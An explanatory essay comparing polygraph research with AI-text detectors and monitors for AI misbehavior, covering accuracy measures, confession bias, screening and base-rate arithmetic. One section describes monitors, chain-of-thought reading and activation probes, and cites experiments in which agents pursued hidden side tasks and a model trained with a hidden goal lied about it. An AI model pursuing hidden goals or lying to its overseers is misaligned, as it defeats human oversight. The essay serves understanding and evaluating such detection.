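# What Lie Detection Research Teaches About Detectors of AI-Generated Text and AI Misbehavior

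## What do polygraphs, AI-text detectors and AI misbehavior monitors measure?

Lie detection means inferring from a person's body or behavior whether they are telling the truth. Its best-known instrument, the polygraph, dates from the early twentieth century. Police forces and security agencies, especially in the United States, use it to question suspects and vet staff. Two newer kinds of software make similar inferences about AI systems and their output. AI-text detectors score how likely it is that a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) wrote a passage, and schools and publishers use them to check authorship. Misbehavior monitors track what AI systems do and flag lying, cheating or sabotage.

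People use polygraphs, AI-text detectors and AI misbehavior monitors to learn facts that nobody can observe directly, such as whether a suspect is lying or who wrote an essay. Each tool instead measures something that tends to accompany the fact.

### The polygraph

A polygraph records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweating, while an examiner asks yes/no questions. The resulting record is called the chart. According to the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review for the US government, practitioners claim that these bodily reactions are stronger when people lie. They do not claim that the machine detects deceit itself. The idea that lying strengthens bodily reactions goes back at least to 1917, when the psychologist William Marston found raised blood pressure in people who were deceiving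 and attributed it to fear.

People's bodies differ a great deal in how strongly they react, so the size of one reaction means little by itself. The examiner therefore compares the same person's reactions to different questions. The oldest format compares a question about the crime, such as "Did you rob the bank on Friday?", with a trivial one, such as "Is today Monday?" The weakness of this format is that an innocent suspect may well react more to the question about the robbery too.

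The comparison question test is meant to fix this problem. Along with questions about the crime, such as a robbery, the examiner asks comparison questions that should make almost anybody uncomfortable, such as "Have you ever stolen a small object from your place of work?" The examiner chooses these in an interview beforehand and expects most people to lie when answering them. In theory, an innocent person can truthfully deny the robbery and worries more about the petty theft, so they react more strongly to the comparison question. A guilty person lies on both but reacts more strongly to the robbery question because they have much more to fear from it. The examiner typically scores each comparison from +3 to −3, adds up the scores, and reports deception, no deception or an inconclusive result.

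The test depends on innocent people being more troubled by the comparison question than by the relevant one, and a truthful suspect who is terrified of a false accusation may not be. The interview also affects the result. Examiners use it to convince the examinee that the machine will catch any lie, sometimes with a demonstration that involves a trick. The National Research Council therefore treats a polygraph result as the product of both an interrogation and a measurement.

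The concealed information test measures whether a person recognizes details of a crime, rather than whether they are lying. Suppose a burglar came in through the bathroom window and the police have kept that detail secret. The examiner asks where the burglar entered and reads out five options: front entrance, kitchen door, bathroom window, balcony and second-floor room. Someone who was there should react most strongly to the bathroom window. If the options are equally plausible, an innocent person has a one in five chance of doing the same. Over five such questions, an innocent person's chance of reacting most strongly to the right answer every time is one in 3,125, provided none of the details has leaked.

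That arithmetic is attractive, but the format needs an examiner who knows facts about a particular event that the public does not. It suits a specific-incident test, in which the examiner questions suspects about one known event. It doesn't work for screening, which means testing a whole population with no particular event or suspect in view. An agency asking thousands of employees whether they have ever committed sabotage has no such facts to ask about, so it has to use generic questions. Nobody has been able to test polygraph screening systematically on its real targets, spies and terrorists.

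### AI-text detectors

Early detectors relied on how predictable a text is. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, the next token, which may be a piece of a word). One can run an essay through such a model and note, at each position, what probability the model gave to the word that the author actually used. Perplexity summarizes those probabilities:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ )

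Here N is the number of words and pᵢ is the probability of the i-th word given the words before it. If every probability is one in ten, the perplexity is 10, and if every word is certain, it is 1. Language models write by picking likely words, so their text tends to have low perplexity. *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) found that, in a benchmark of question-and-answer texts, output from current models had systematically lower perplexity than human writing.

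Burstiness, the usual companion measure, is how much this predictability varies over the text, and it is supposedly higher in human writing. Some tools use variation in sentence length as a cruder stand-in. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) did the same in its analysis of Reddit posts.

A low perplexity shows that a text is easy for a particular model to predict, but human writing can be easy to predict too. The Declaration of Independence is a standard example. It appears in language models' training data, so they predict it very well, and a perplexity-based detector is liable to flag it as AI-generated. In *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, Emi and Spero (2024) gave this as a reason for building their commercial detector, Pangram, differently.

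Pangram is a neural network trained on texts labeled human or AI to classify new ones. Emi and Spero started with about 28 million human documents, all from 2021 or earlier so that few would contain AI text. They had language models write "mirrors", passages that match the human ones in content. Mirroring every document would have cost too much, so they trained a first version and ran it on the human documents. They then added the ones it wrongly flagged as AI, along with their mirrors, to the training set and trained again.

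GPTZero, another well-known detector, has moved the same way. It launched in January 2023 on perplexity and burstiness, but its founder, Edward Tian, in *Perplexity, burstiness, and statistical AI detection*, dates the switch to a trained neural network to autumn 2023. (Descriptions of GPTZero as a perplexity tool still circulate, including one in a 2026 test by the research group Epoch AI, and they are out of date.)

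A classifier learns whatever features separate human text from AI text, including ones its builders didn't intend. AI answers tend to be longer than human ones, so a detector could score well by measuring length alone. To prevent this, Baidya and colleagues matched each human answer with an AI answer within 20% of its length before training their detectors. Some of these detectors used 22 hand-picked features, such as comma density and the share of hedging words, so their inputs are known, but with a large neural network it is hard to tell which features drive the score.

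Watermarking instead relies on a statistical pattern that the maker of a language model adds to the model's output so that it can be detected later. This requires the maker's cooperation, which the detectors described above have to work without.

### Misbehavior monitors

AI systems increasingly work as agents that carry out long tasks by running commands, editing files and sending messages. People cannot check all of this by hand. OpenAI gives the example of 10,000 lines of complex code, which no human could realistically review. Developers therefore use automated monitors to watch their agents. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) defines a monitor as a trusted system that flags specific behaviors in another, usually more powerful, model. Monitors differ mainly in what they take as input.

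One design uses a second language model to read the agent's actions. Hollinsworth and colleagues gave an agent an ordinary task and, in some runs, a hidden side task that the user had not asked for. The monitoring model read the record of commands and results, without the agent's reasoning, and gave each step a suspicion score from 0 to 100. Similar systems are in daily use. According to the trade outlet IT Brief Australia, OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviews each session within 30 minutes of its end and assigns a category and a severity level.

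A monitor can also read the agent's "chain of thought", the reasoning that many models write before they answer or act. This can expose a plan before the agent carries it out, and OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes it as potentially far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. It works only if the written reasoning accurately reflects what drives the model's behavior.

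The remaining design, the probe, is a small classifier trained on a language model's activations rather than on text. Activations are the long lists of numbers the model computes as it processes each word. In the simplest version, the probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, trained a probe on pairs of truthful and deceptive answers. In one pair, a company's AI system can see a log entry recording that the company's app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer reports the incident and the deceptive one denies it. The probe used activations from one layer in the middle of the model, at the last word of the answer.

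Probes take little extra compute because the model computes its activations anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google now runs probes on its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, not lies.

After each action, Hollinsworth and colleagues also inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", filled in the answer "Yes" and then "No", and took the difference between the two probe scores. This removes the effect of anything in the situation that raises or lowers both scores together, much as a polygraph examiner compares a suspect's responses only with that suspect's other responses.

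### Inference without a source

When a plagiarism checker flags a paragraph, it also shows the earlier text, so a teacher can compare the two. Chambers and Kelley point out that AI-text detectors return a label and a probability but no evidence that anyone could cross-check, and even the probability can mislead if one takes it as a degree of certainty. A polygraph chart shows that the heart sped up after a certain question, but fear, anger or stress could have produced the same trace. The National Research Council draws an analogy with airport X-rays, which seems most useful for where it fails. When an X-ray shows a suspicious shape, an officer opens the bag, but a teacher usually has no similar way to check a flagged essay.

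Action monitors come closest to measuring misbehavior directly, since an engineer can read the flagged command in the log and see what the agent did. But whether the agent was knowingly deceiving anyone is still an inference, and in some cases no transcript could settle it. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two models that both denied having the same hidden goal. One had been trained to have the goal, so its denial was a lie, while the other model's identical denial was true. The researchers could tell which model was lying only because they knew how each had been trained.

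### Scoring a detector against the truth

Measuring how often a detector errs requires ground truth, which is independent knowledge of what really happened. For AI-text detectors, this is fairly easy to get. Epoch AI used 495 passages published before 2022, which are very unlikely to be AI-written because they predate ChatGPT. Polygraph researchers can stage a mock crime in the laboratory, but outside the laboratory the truth is harder to establish, and sometimes examiners have not settled what they are looking for. Among the first 2,000 people in a US Department of Energy screening program, 85 showed a significant reaction and were cleared after admitting minor security lapses. Officials told the National Research Council that the program was looking for serious breaches. By that standard, all 85 were false alarms, unless some had committed serious breaches they did not admit. Examiners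 seemed to count the 85 as successes, but then every employee who passed the test despite a similar lapse should count as a miss. The council's committee heard repeatedly that almost everyone with a clearance has at least one such lapse.

With AI systems, the difficulty is establishing what a model "believes" or intends. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. A model told to play a dishonest character, for example, may be deceiving or just following instructions. Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid part of this problem by training on a narrower target, statements that contradict something established earlier in the same transcript.

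Once the ground truth is in hand, four numbers describe how a detector did. Take an invented case of 100 essays, of which a language model wrote 20 and students wrote 80:

| | AI-written | Human-written | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 (true positives) | 4 (false positives) | 22 |
| Not flagged | 2 (false negatives) | 76 (true negatives) | 78 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are true cases, meaning those the test is meant to detect, and here it is 20%. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the test flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags, here 4 of 80, or 5%. Of the 22 flagged essays, 4 are innocent, so a flagged essay has an 18% chance of being innocent even though the false positive rate is 5%. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are true cases,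 here 18 of 22, or 82%. The false positive index gives the same information as a ratio, the number of innocent cases flagged for each true case flagged, here 4 to 18, or about 0.22. These last two measures depend on the base rate as well as on the detector, and they get worse as true cases become rarer.

Most detectors produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a case is flagged. The National Research Council insists that this is a policy choice. It calculates that, with the same accuracy, a polygraph test would catch 50% of liars and wrongly flag 12% of truthful people at a high threshold, but catch 88% of liars and wrongly flag 50% of truthful people at a lower one. Human readers can also apply different thresholds without anyone intending it. When six experienced interpreters rated the same 30 polygraph charts in a 1981 study, the same nominal cutoff would have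 given false positive rates from 27% to 76%, depending on the interpreter.

To compare tests regardless of threshold, researchers plot sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible threshold and measure the area under the curve. This area, called the accuracy index (AUROC in machine-learning papers), is 0.5 for a test no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one. The index differs from the percentage correct. On the National Research Council's model curves, a test with an index of 0.9 gets about 82% of cases right at the threshold where it does equally well on liars and truth-tellers. Percentage correct is also a poor measure, because a detector that never flagged anything would be right on 80 of the 100 essays in the table.

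All these figures concern criterion validity, which is how well test results agree with ground truth. Construct validity is whether there is a tested explanation of why the thing measured should track the thing the test is meant to detect. For the polygraph, that means evidence for every link from lying to arousal to the trace on the chart. Such evidence matters most when the test is used on kinds of people, or against tricks, that no study has covered. Incremental validity is what a test adds to the evidence already available. A detector that flagged only essays whose authors had already confessed to using AI would have no incremental validity, however accurate it was.

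## How accurate is the polygraph, and why is it less trustworthy for screening?

Most research on polygraph accuracy concerns specific-incident tests, and most of that research uses mock crimes. The National Research Council found 194 studies that scored polygraph results against the truth, but only 57 met its minimum standards and gave enough data to calculate accuracy. The standards were basic ones, for example that a study include both guilty and innocent people and that the charts be scored by someone who did not know which was which. The council rated only 18% of the 57 as good on internal validity, which is how well a study rules out other explanations for its result.

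### What the 57 studies found

In a typical laboratory study, some volunteers commit a mock theft, others do not, and all of them deny the theft to a polygraph examiner. The National Research Council collected 52 datasets from such studies, covering 3,099 examinations. The median accuracy index was 0.86, and the middle half of the datasets fell between 0.81 and 0.91. On the council's model curves, an index of 0.86 corresponds to about 78% correct verdicts when the threshold is set so that the test is equally accurate for liars and truth-tellers.

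The seven field datasets covered 582 tests from the case files of police agencies and polygraph examiners. Their median index was 0.89, statistically indistinguishable from the laboratory figure.

Results varied widely between studies. At thresholds that flagged about 10% of truthful people, sensitivity ranged from 43% to 100%, and at thresholds that flagged 30%, it ranged from 64% to 100%. Small samples explain some of this, since the median laboratory study had 48 participants, but many of the studies differed by more than their margins of error. The committee found no explanation in the source of funding, the quality of the study or the test format. Concealed information tests had a median index of 0.88 and comparison question tests 0.85, a gap that chance could explain. Newer studies were no more accurate than older ones. A police force therefore can't tell from a review's figure of 0.86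 whether its own examiners will perform like those in the best studies or the worst.

The National Research Council concluded that specific-incident tests can tell lying from truth-telling "at rates well above chance, though well below perfection." It limited this conclusion to people like those in the studies, who had no training in countermeasures, which are tricks such as biting one's tongue during comparison questions. In some experiments, countermeasures helped liars pass after brief instruction.

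### Why accuracy in practice is probably lower

The committee believed all these figures were too high, partly because the stakes in the laboratory studies were so low, but it could not estimate by how much. A suspect who fails a real test may lose a job or go to prison, while a student who fails a mock-crime test may lose a small bonus. One 1988 review classed a bonus of $5 as a strong incentive.

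Higher stakes could make the polygraph more or less accurate. Guilty people might react more strongly to the relevant questions, which would help the test, but innocent people might also be frightened into reacting the same way, which would produce more false positives. The National Research Council committee admitted that theory gave no clear answer. Among the specific-incident studies it reviewed, only one laboratory experiment had stakes that mattered to people's lives outside the polygraph room, and it was too small to be useful.

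It relied instead on experience in medicine, where diagnostic tests seldom do as well in general use as in their first evaluations. Early evaluations tend to use clear-cut cases, expert technicians and well-kept equipment. Mock-crime studies have the same advantages. The guilty participants have all just committed the same act, so they remember it and know they did it, and the examiners are usually better trained than those in the field. This is an argument by analogy, and practitioners reject it, but they have not shown that laboratory studies underestimate accuracy.

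Field studies have realistic stakes, but the examiner normally knows the evidence before the test begins. An examiner who thinks a suspect is guilty may emphasize the questions about the crime, and the suspect may react to that emphasis. Researchers often have someone who doesn't know the case rescore the charts, but rescoring can't remove the examiner's influence on the suspect's reactions.

Don Grubin, a forensic psychiatrist who helped introduce polygraph tests for sex offenders in Britain, debated the psychologist Aldert Vrij in *The Polygraph*, a 2025 debate hosted by the British security research center CREST. Grubin said that O.J. Simpson had failed two comparison question tests about his former wife's murder, and suggested that the test had worked. Vrij answered that most people already assumed Simpson was guilty, so an examiner who shared that belief would get a guilty result. Grubin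 agreed that examiner bias can be a problem but blamed it on bad practice, which he thinks supervision can correct.

There is little direct evidence on how much examiners' expectations matter. The National Research Council found one experiment that gave examiners an expectation before the test. It covered only 28 examinations and found no effect. In another experiment, expectations changed how examiners scored charts that had earlier been inconclusive, but not charts with a clear result.

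The problem with ground truth is easier to demonstrate. To find out who was really guilty, field researchers mostly rely on confessions, and the polygraph test helps to produce those confessions. An examiner tells a suspect that he has failed and interrogates him, and he confesses. The National Research Council gives an example of what this does to a study:

1. Suppose that 300 guilty suspects take the test. 200 fail and 100 pass, so the true sensitivity is 67%.
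2. Police press harder on the suspects who failed, and 30% of them confess. That makes 60 confessions.
3. Only 10% of those who passed confess, which makes 10.
4. A researcher who uses only the cases confirmed by confession sees 70 guilty people, of whom 60 failed. The study reports a sensitivity of 86%.

One can put this as a formula:

apparent sensitivity = ks / (ks + 1 − s)

Here s is the true sensitivity, and k is a guilty person's chance of confessing after failing the test divided by their chance of confessing after passing it. In the example k is 3. The study gives the right answer only if k is 1, meaning the test result doesn't affect who confesses. If k is 9, a coin toss (s = 0.5) would appear to catch 90% of liars.

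The same selection can exclude false positives from a study. When an innocent suspect fails the polygraph and does not confess, the case may stay unsolved, and unsolved cases do not enter the study.

### A murder investigation with DNA evidence

False confessions make the problem worse, because a researcher may count a polygraph error as a success. Theresa Fusco disappeared on Long Island, New York, in November 1984, and her body was found about a month later. In 1985 police gave a polygraph test to John Kogut, who was 21, told him that he had failed, and interrogated him for another 15 hours. Police said he confessed six times. A jury convicted him in 1986, and another jury convicted two other men later that year. DNA tests later showed that semen found in Fusco's body did not come from any of the three men. They left prison in 2003. Kogut was acquitted at a second trial in 2005, and prosecutors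 dropped the charges against the other two. Before the DNA results, a study that used confessions as ground truth would have counted Kogut's polygraph as a correct detection.

The later lawsuits also revealed the police records of the other polygraph tests in the investigation. Honts and Handler, in *A Case Study of the Validity of the Arther Examination Procedures* (2013), found records of 27 tests, 21 of which ended in a definite verdict. DNA evidence, which did not depend on the polygraph, had excluded nine of those 21 people as the source of the semen, and examiners had judged four of the nine deceptive.

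A test that correctly classified 95% of innocent people would make four or more errors in nine cases only about six times in 10,000. The case is therefore strong evidence against very high accuracy for this technique. It is much weaker evidence against moderate accuracy, since a test that correctly classified 80% of innocent people would do this badly about 9% of the time. Treating the nine as innocent also assumes that the semen came from the killer, or from everyone involved if there was more than one person. Prosecutors at Kogut's second trial argued that Fusco had earlier had consensual sex with someone else, but the court acquitted Kogut.

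Charles Honts, a psychologist and polygraph examiner who testified for Kogut's defense, rescored Kogut's chart with a numerical system and got a truthful result. He and Handler blame the technique, developed by the examiner Richard Arther, rather than the polygraph in general. Arther's examiners asked a long series of questions meant to provoke signs of guilt, usually went through the test questions only twice, and scored the charts by overall impression. In the one published field study of the technique, by Frank Horvath in 1977, it gave the correct result for 51% of innocent people.

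Few examiners still use Arther's method, so the case is little evidence of how accurate better methods are. But it does show that an examiner can be far more confident than his accuracy justifies. In 1976 Arther claimed that his technique was 99.999% accurate and wrote that he had never made a "known error." An examiner can make many errors without knowing it if he seldom learns the truth about the people he has failed.

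### The dispute over specific-incident tests

Supporters of the polygraph have assembled larger reviews since 2003. The American Polygraph Association, the largest professional body of examiners, commissioned one to learn which techniques met a standard it was about to impose on its members. *Meta-Analytic Survey of Criterion Accuracy of Validated Polygraph Techniques* (2011), by Gougler, Nelson and colleagues, pooled 38 studies containing 3,723 examinations. It reported an accuracy of 89% for tests about a single issue. This figure is the average of the share of liars and the share of truthful people whom examiners classified correctly, so it is a different measure from the council's accuracy index, which was also 0.89 for field studies. It excludes inconclusive tests, which made up 11% of the total. If those are counted, about 79% of the people tested got a correct verdict.

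Gougler and colleagues are fairly candid about their survey's weak points. They set aside two techniques that scored above 99%, because the techniques' developers had taken part in the studies and the results did not fit those of any other technique. For one of these, the data first sent to the committee contained only cases that the scorers had got right. They also accept that relying on confessions may have inflated their figures. Although every technique in the survey caught liars more often than chance, they found too little evidence to say that every technique did better than chance at clearing truthful people.

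*A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test* (Honts, Thurber and Handler, 2021) combined 138 datasets, 43% of which were too recent for the council's review. Its main measure is the correlation between the verdict and the truth, which is 0 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one. An inconclusive result counts against the test, but less than an error does. The overall correlation was 0.69. In 11 studies around the median, 86% of verdicts were correct, excluding inconclusive tests. The paper compares this with the 54% that people typically achieve when they judge lies without a machine.

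Honts and colleagues also used their data to answer the objection about low stakes. The correlation was 0.61 in experiments that offered no reward for passing, 0.65 in those that offered one, and 0.76 where the result had real consequences. They take this as evidence that accuracy rises steadily with motivation and that laboratory studies, if anything, underestimate accuracy in the field.

Almost all the tests with real consequences were field tests, and almost all the field studies used confessions as ground truth. Real stakes might explain the increase from 0.65 to 0.76, but so might the selection of cases by confession. In the experiments, where confessions played no part, offering a reward made no statistically significant difference.

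Honts and colleagues have one check on whether confessions inflate the field results. Two of the field studies used a paired method, which tests people whose accounts contradict each other, so at least one of them must be lying. These studies found correlations of 0.72 and 0.80, against an average of 0.71 for all the field studies. If confessions were greatly inflating the other results, we would expect these two to be lower. This seems to be the best reply to the confession problem so far, though it rests on only two studies and critics dispute the method.

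The best-known critics are William Iacono and Gershon Ben-Shakhar. Iacono and Ben-Shakhar (2019), in *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique*, reviewed the research since 2003, including a new method for estimating accuracy. They accept that the comparison question test does better than chance. But they conclude that the quality of research has changed little and that the test's error rate is still unknown. They also revived a thought experiment from 1991, in which Iacono described how a test with no better than chance accuracy could appear highly accurate in a field study. (The formula above shows how confessions could have this effect.)

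Honts and Thurber (2019) replied in *Analyzing Iacono's Thought Experiment* that Iacono appeared to have worked backward from the conclusion he wanted. Honts and colleagues later added that none of the 42 peer-reviewed field studies in their meta-analysis had found as many false positives as true positives. I don't think that can settle the matter, because under the thought experiment, the test would look accurate in field studies whether or not it was.

 

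The dispute also involves commercial interests. Honts and Handler are licensed examiners who work as expert witnesses, and Handler edits the polygraph profession's journal. The National Research Council noted that agencies that rely on the polygraph had paid for most of the research on it, although studies with different funders reported similar accuracy.

Some of the disagreement comes from a misreading of the council's figures. Iacono and Ben-Shakhar complain that supporters have misrepresented its report. For example, Honts and Handler's paper on the Fusco case lists the report among reviews that put accuracy at around 90%. In the CREST debate, Grubin said that the council had reported accuracy of 80–90% for single-issue tests, and Vrij accepted the figure. The 80–90% figure appears to come from the council's range of 0.81 to 0.91 for the accuracy index. On the council's model curves,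 that range corresponds to about 73–83% correct at the balanced threshold, before any allowance for overestimation.

Agencies can also use the test in ways that make it less accurate. According to Honts and colleagues, an FBI supervisor testified in a 2016 case that the bureau tried hard to avoid missing liars, cared little about false positives, and treated inconclusive results as signs of deception. Honts calculated that only 17% of innocent people would avoid interrogation under this policy.

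### Why these results do not carry over to screening

In screening there is no known incident, so even the relevant questions have to be vague, such as "Have you had any unauthorized foreign contacts?" The National Research Council points out that this resembles a comparison question, which also asks about unspecified past acts. If the two kinds of question are alike, liars and truthful people will probably differ less in how they react to them.

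Vague questions also leave people unsure whether they are guilty. Suppose two employees each once went to the bathroom without locking a classified computer, and an examiner asks them about security violations. One may decide that this doesn't count and calmly answer no, while the other may answer no and worry about it. Their charts will differ although they did the same thing. Participants in a mock-crime study don't have this doubt, because the researchers have told them whether to steal the money.

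Screening results are also hard to check afterward. Police may eventually solve a robbery, but nobody can confirm that an employee has never passed on a secret. The National Research Council found no federal agency with a clear and stable rule for what counted as a success, so the confusion in the Department of Energy's program was typical.

For these reasons the committee concluded that screening is "almost certainly" less accurate than specific-incident testing. Screening for spies also produces mostly false alarms, because nearly everyone tested is innocent.

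Grubin agrees that screening is less accurate but gives a different explanation. He said in the CREST debate that screening questions can be quite concrete, such as whether a sex offender has had unsupervised contact with a child. He thinks the problem is too little data. A single-issue test might ask three relevant questions about the same act, three times each, which gives nine measurements. A screening test with three topics gives only three for each. More topics also mean more chances of a false alarm. If each of three topics had an independent 10% chance of wrongly flagging a truthful person, 27% of truthful people would fail the test.

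Earlier in the debate, Vrij argued that concrete questions don't solve the problem, because the examiner doesn't know what the person has done. An offender can truthfully deny the act in the question while hiding a different one. The two explanations are compatible, and narrowing the questions to fix one problem would tend to worsen the other.

### The screening studies

Few researchers have tried to measure screening accuracy, and most of those who did used staged offenses. Barland, Honts and Barger reported three such experiments in 1989. In the first, examiners missed 66% of the guilty participants, though the examiners did not all use the same questions or methods. In the second, examiners caught more of the guilty participants but had little success identifying which offense each had committed. The third retested people from the first, which makes its results hard to interpret.

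The failure to identify the offense matters because an examiner who sees a strong reaction to a question usually wants to ask more about it. According to the National Research Council, several studies suggest that these reactions are no better than chance for choosing which question to pursue, although two others had better results. If the examiner pursues the wrong question, a spy could satisfy the examiner by admitting to a minor lapse in that area.

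The Test for Espionage and Sabotage, which the US government developed for screening, did much better. In the one study of it that met the council's standards, the accuracy index was 0.90. The test caught about 85% of liars and wrongly flagged about 22% of truthful people.

However, the researchers had told guilty participants to confess as soon as an examiner confronted them, so when someone failed the test and did not confess, the examiner knew the verdict was probably wrong. The examiner then asked further questions to see whether something other than lying could explain the reaction, and the researchers removed some of these participants from the study. Nobody looked for similar reasons to remove guilty participants who had failed. Suppose 30 of 100 innocent people fail and the researchers remove ten of them. The study would then report 20 failures among 90 people, a false positive rate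 of 22% instead of 30%.

Only one study used a real screening program. It covered 769 polygraph tests of applicants for security jobs at Atlanta's airport between 1995 and 1997, and the polygraph's accuracy index was 0.81. Examiners asked about traffic and felony convictions, bankruptcies and recent marijuana use, so the researchers could check many of the answers against public records and urine tests. The study therefore had better ground truth than most field studies, although it relied on confessions in an unreported number of cases.

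But the study is a poor guide to security screening, partly because it asked questions with checkable answers. An applicant knows whether a Georgia court has convicted him of a felony, but he may not know whether a careless conversation was a security violation. More than three quarters of the applicants had also lied about at least one question, whereas hardly any employees of a security agency are spies. The examiners scored the charts by impression, which is why the National Research Council left the study out of its main analysis.

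The later reviews do not establish how accurate screening is either. Gougler and colleagues found an accuracy of 85% for tests covering several issues, again leaving out inconclusive results (12.5%). That figure includes studies of the Test for Espionage and Sabotage, but also tests about several aspects of one known crime. The difference from the 89% for single-issue tests was not statistically significant. Honts and colleagues excluded broad pre-employment screening from their meta-analysis.

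In the CREST debate, Grubin nevertheless estimated that screening tests are right at least 80% of the time. He cited a British program with more than 10,000 tests, in which about two thirds of the sex offenders who failed later disclosed something that explained the result. Vrij said that no peer-reviewed research supported the 80% figure.

Grubin's disclosures have the same weakness as confessions in criminal cases. An offender who fails is under pressure to say something, and may offer a small admission, true or not, to satisfy the examiner. The examiner then counts the test as correct. Offenders who pass face no such pressure, so if they lied, the examiner is unlikely to find out. Even if every disclosure were accurate, the figure would show only that many of the offenders who failed had lied, not how many liars passed.

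Better studies of screening are possible. Grubin suggested a mock job screening that asks people about facts in their backgrounds the researchers already know. In 2003 the National Research Council proposed sending trained actors into real screening programs, posing as applicants with something to hide. It also suggested mixing the charts of spies caught by other means with those of randomly chosen employees, to see whether examiners could identify the spies. Vrij and Grubin agreed that researchers still need to study screening in both the laboratory and the field, and Grubin asked whether anyone in the audience could fund the work.

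## Why are most alarms false when the thing sought is rare?

A test can have a low false positive rate and still give mostly false alarms. If an agency employs a thousand loyal people for every spy, a test that flags 1% of the loyal people will flag ten of them for each spy it could catch.

### From error rates to the meaning of an alarm

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given evidence, shows how the share of alarms that are false depends on the base rate. Here b is the base rate, s is the sensitivity, f is the false positive rate, and N is the number of people an agency tests.

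1. N × b of them are guilty. The test flags a share s of these, which makes N × b × s true positives.
2. The other N × (1 − b) are innocent. The test flags a share f of these, which makes N × (1 − b) × f false positives.
3. Dividing the true positives by all the flags gives the positive predictive value, and N cancels out:

positive predictive value = sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

Dividing the false positives by the true positives instead gives the false positive index:

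false positive index = (f / s) × ((1 − b) / b)

The ratio f/s depends on the test and its threshold, while (1 − b)/b depends only on the group being tested. The positive predictive value equals 1 / (1 + false positive index).

Most alarms are false when the index is above 1, which happens when b is below f / (s + f). A test that flags 80% of guilty people and 16% of innocent people therefore gives mostly false alarms in any group where fewer than one person in six is guilty. If the test flagged 90% of guilty people and 1% of innocent people, most alarms would be false only where fewer than about one person in 90 is guilty.

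### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The National Research Council considered a hypothetical agency with 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, which is higher than it thought polygraph screening could achieve. A strict threshold, which the council calls "suspicious", flags people on fairly weak signs of deception, while a lenient or "friendly" one requires strong signs.

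| Threshold | Spies flagged | Spies who pass | Innocent people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Middle | 5 | 5 | 340 | 1.4% |
| Lenient | 2 | 8 | 39 | 4.9% |

With the strict threshold, the agency has to investigate 1,606 people to find eight spies, and it can't tell from the charts which eight they are. With the lenient threshold, nearly all the innocent people pass, but so do eight of the ten spies, and about 95% of the people who fail are still innocent.

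No threshold avoids this trade-off, because some loyal employees react more strongly than some spies do. When an agency makes its threshold more lenient, it clears everyone whose score lies between the old setting and the new one, including some spies. Only a more accurate test, which better separates the scores of spies from those of loyal employees, can reduce both kinds of error at once.

An agency could raise the threshold until half its alarms were true. On the council's model curve for an index of 0.90, it would then catch only about one spy in 250, so an agency with ten spies would probably catch none. The exact figure depends on the shape of the curve, which the council chose for convenience, but it would be similarly low on any plausible curve.

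Moving from the lenient threshold to the middle one catches three more spies and flags 301 more innocent people, or about 100 for each extra spy. Moving from the middle threshold to the strict one catches another three and flags 1,258 more innocent people, or about 420 for each extra spy. Whether a stricter threshold is worth using depends on how much damage a spy does and what happens to the people flagged. The National Research Council points out that false alarms can harm security too, since an agency that suspects hundreds of loyal specialists may lose some of them or deter others from applying.

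Agencies seldom explain how strict their thresholds are, but the share of employees who fail gives some indication. According to the National Research Council, a program that flags 3% of employees, nearly all of them innocent, would catch 48% of serious violators if its accuracy index were 0.90, 25% if it were 0.80, and 14% if it were 0.70. The Department of Energy program flagged 85 of its first 2,000 people, which made it only a little stricter. Such a program may still deter spies who don't know how lenient it is, but the agency shouldn't take a pass as evidence of loyalty. The National Research Council concluded that polygraph screening gave the department "an unacceptable choice" between too many false accusations and too many missed threats.

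### Why the base rate usually matters more than accuracy

The National Research Council calculated how much a better test would help. The table gives the number of innocent people flagged for each guilty person flagged when the threshold is set to catch 80% of guilty people.

| Base rate | Accuracy index 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| 1 in 10 | 6.7 | 5.7 | 4.1 | 1.9 |
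| 1 in 100 | 73 | 63 | 45 | 21 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 741 | 634 | 452 | 208 |

(The 208 is slightly higher than the spy table implies, apparently because the council rounded the false positive rate to 16% there.)

Across each row, replacing a poor test with a very good one cuts the number of false alarms per true alarm to between a quarter and a third of its original value. Down each column, that number grows about 1,000-fold as the thing sought goes from 1 in 2 cases to 1 in 1,000. This is because, in the formula, f/s varies only from 0.74 to 0.21 across these tests, while (1 − b)/b rises from 1 to 999.

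Accuracy matters more at lenient thresholds. At a threshold that catches only 20% of guilty people, the same improvement in the test cuts false alarms from 370 to 20 per true alarm when 1 person in 1,000 is guilty. A test could in principle be accurate enough for most of its alarms to be true. If one employee in 1,000 were a spy, and a test caught 80% of spies and flagged only one innocent person in 10,000, about 89% of the people it flagged would be spies. But its false positive rate would have to be more than a thousand times lower than the polygraph's at the strict threshold in the council's example.

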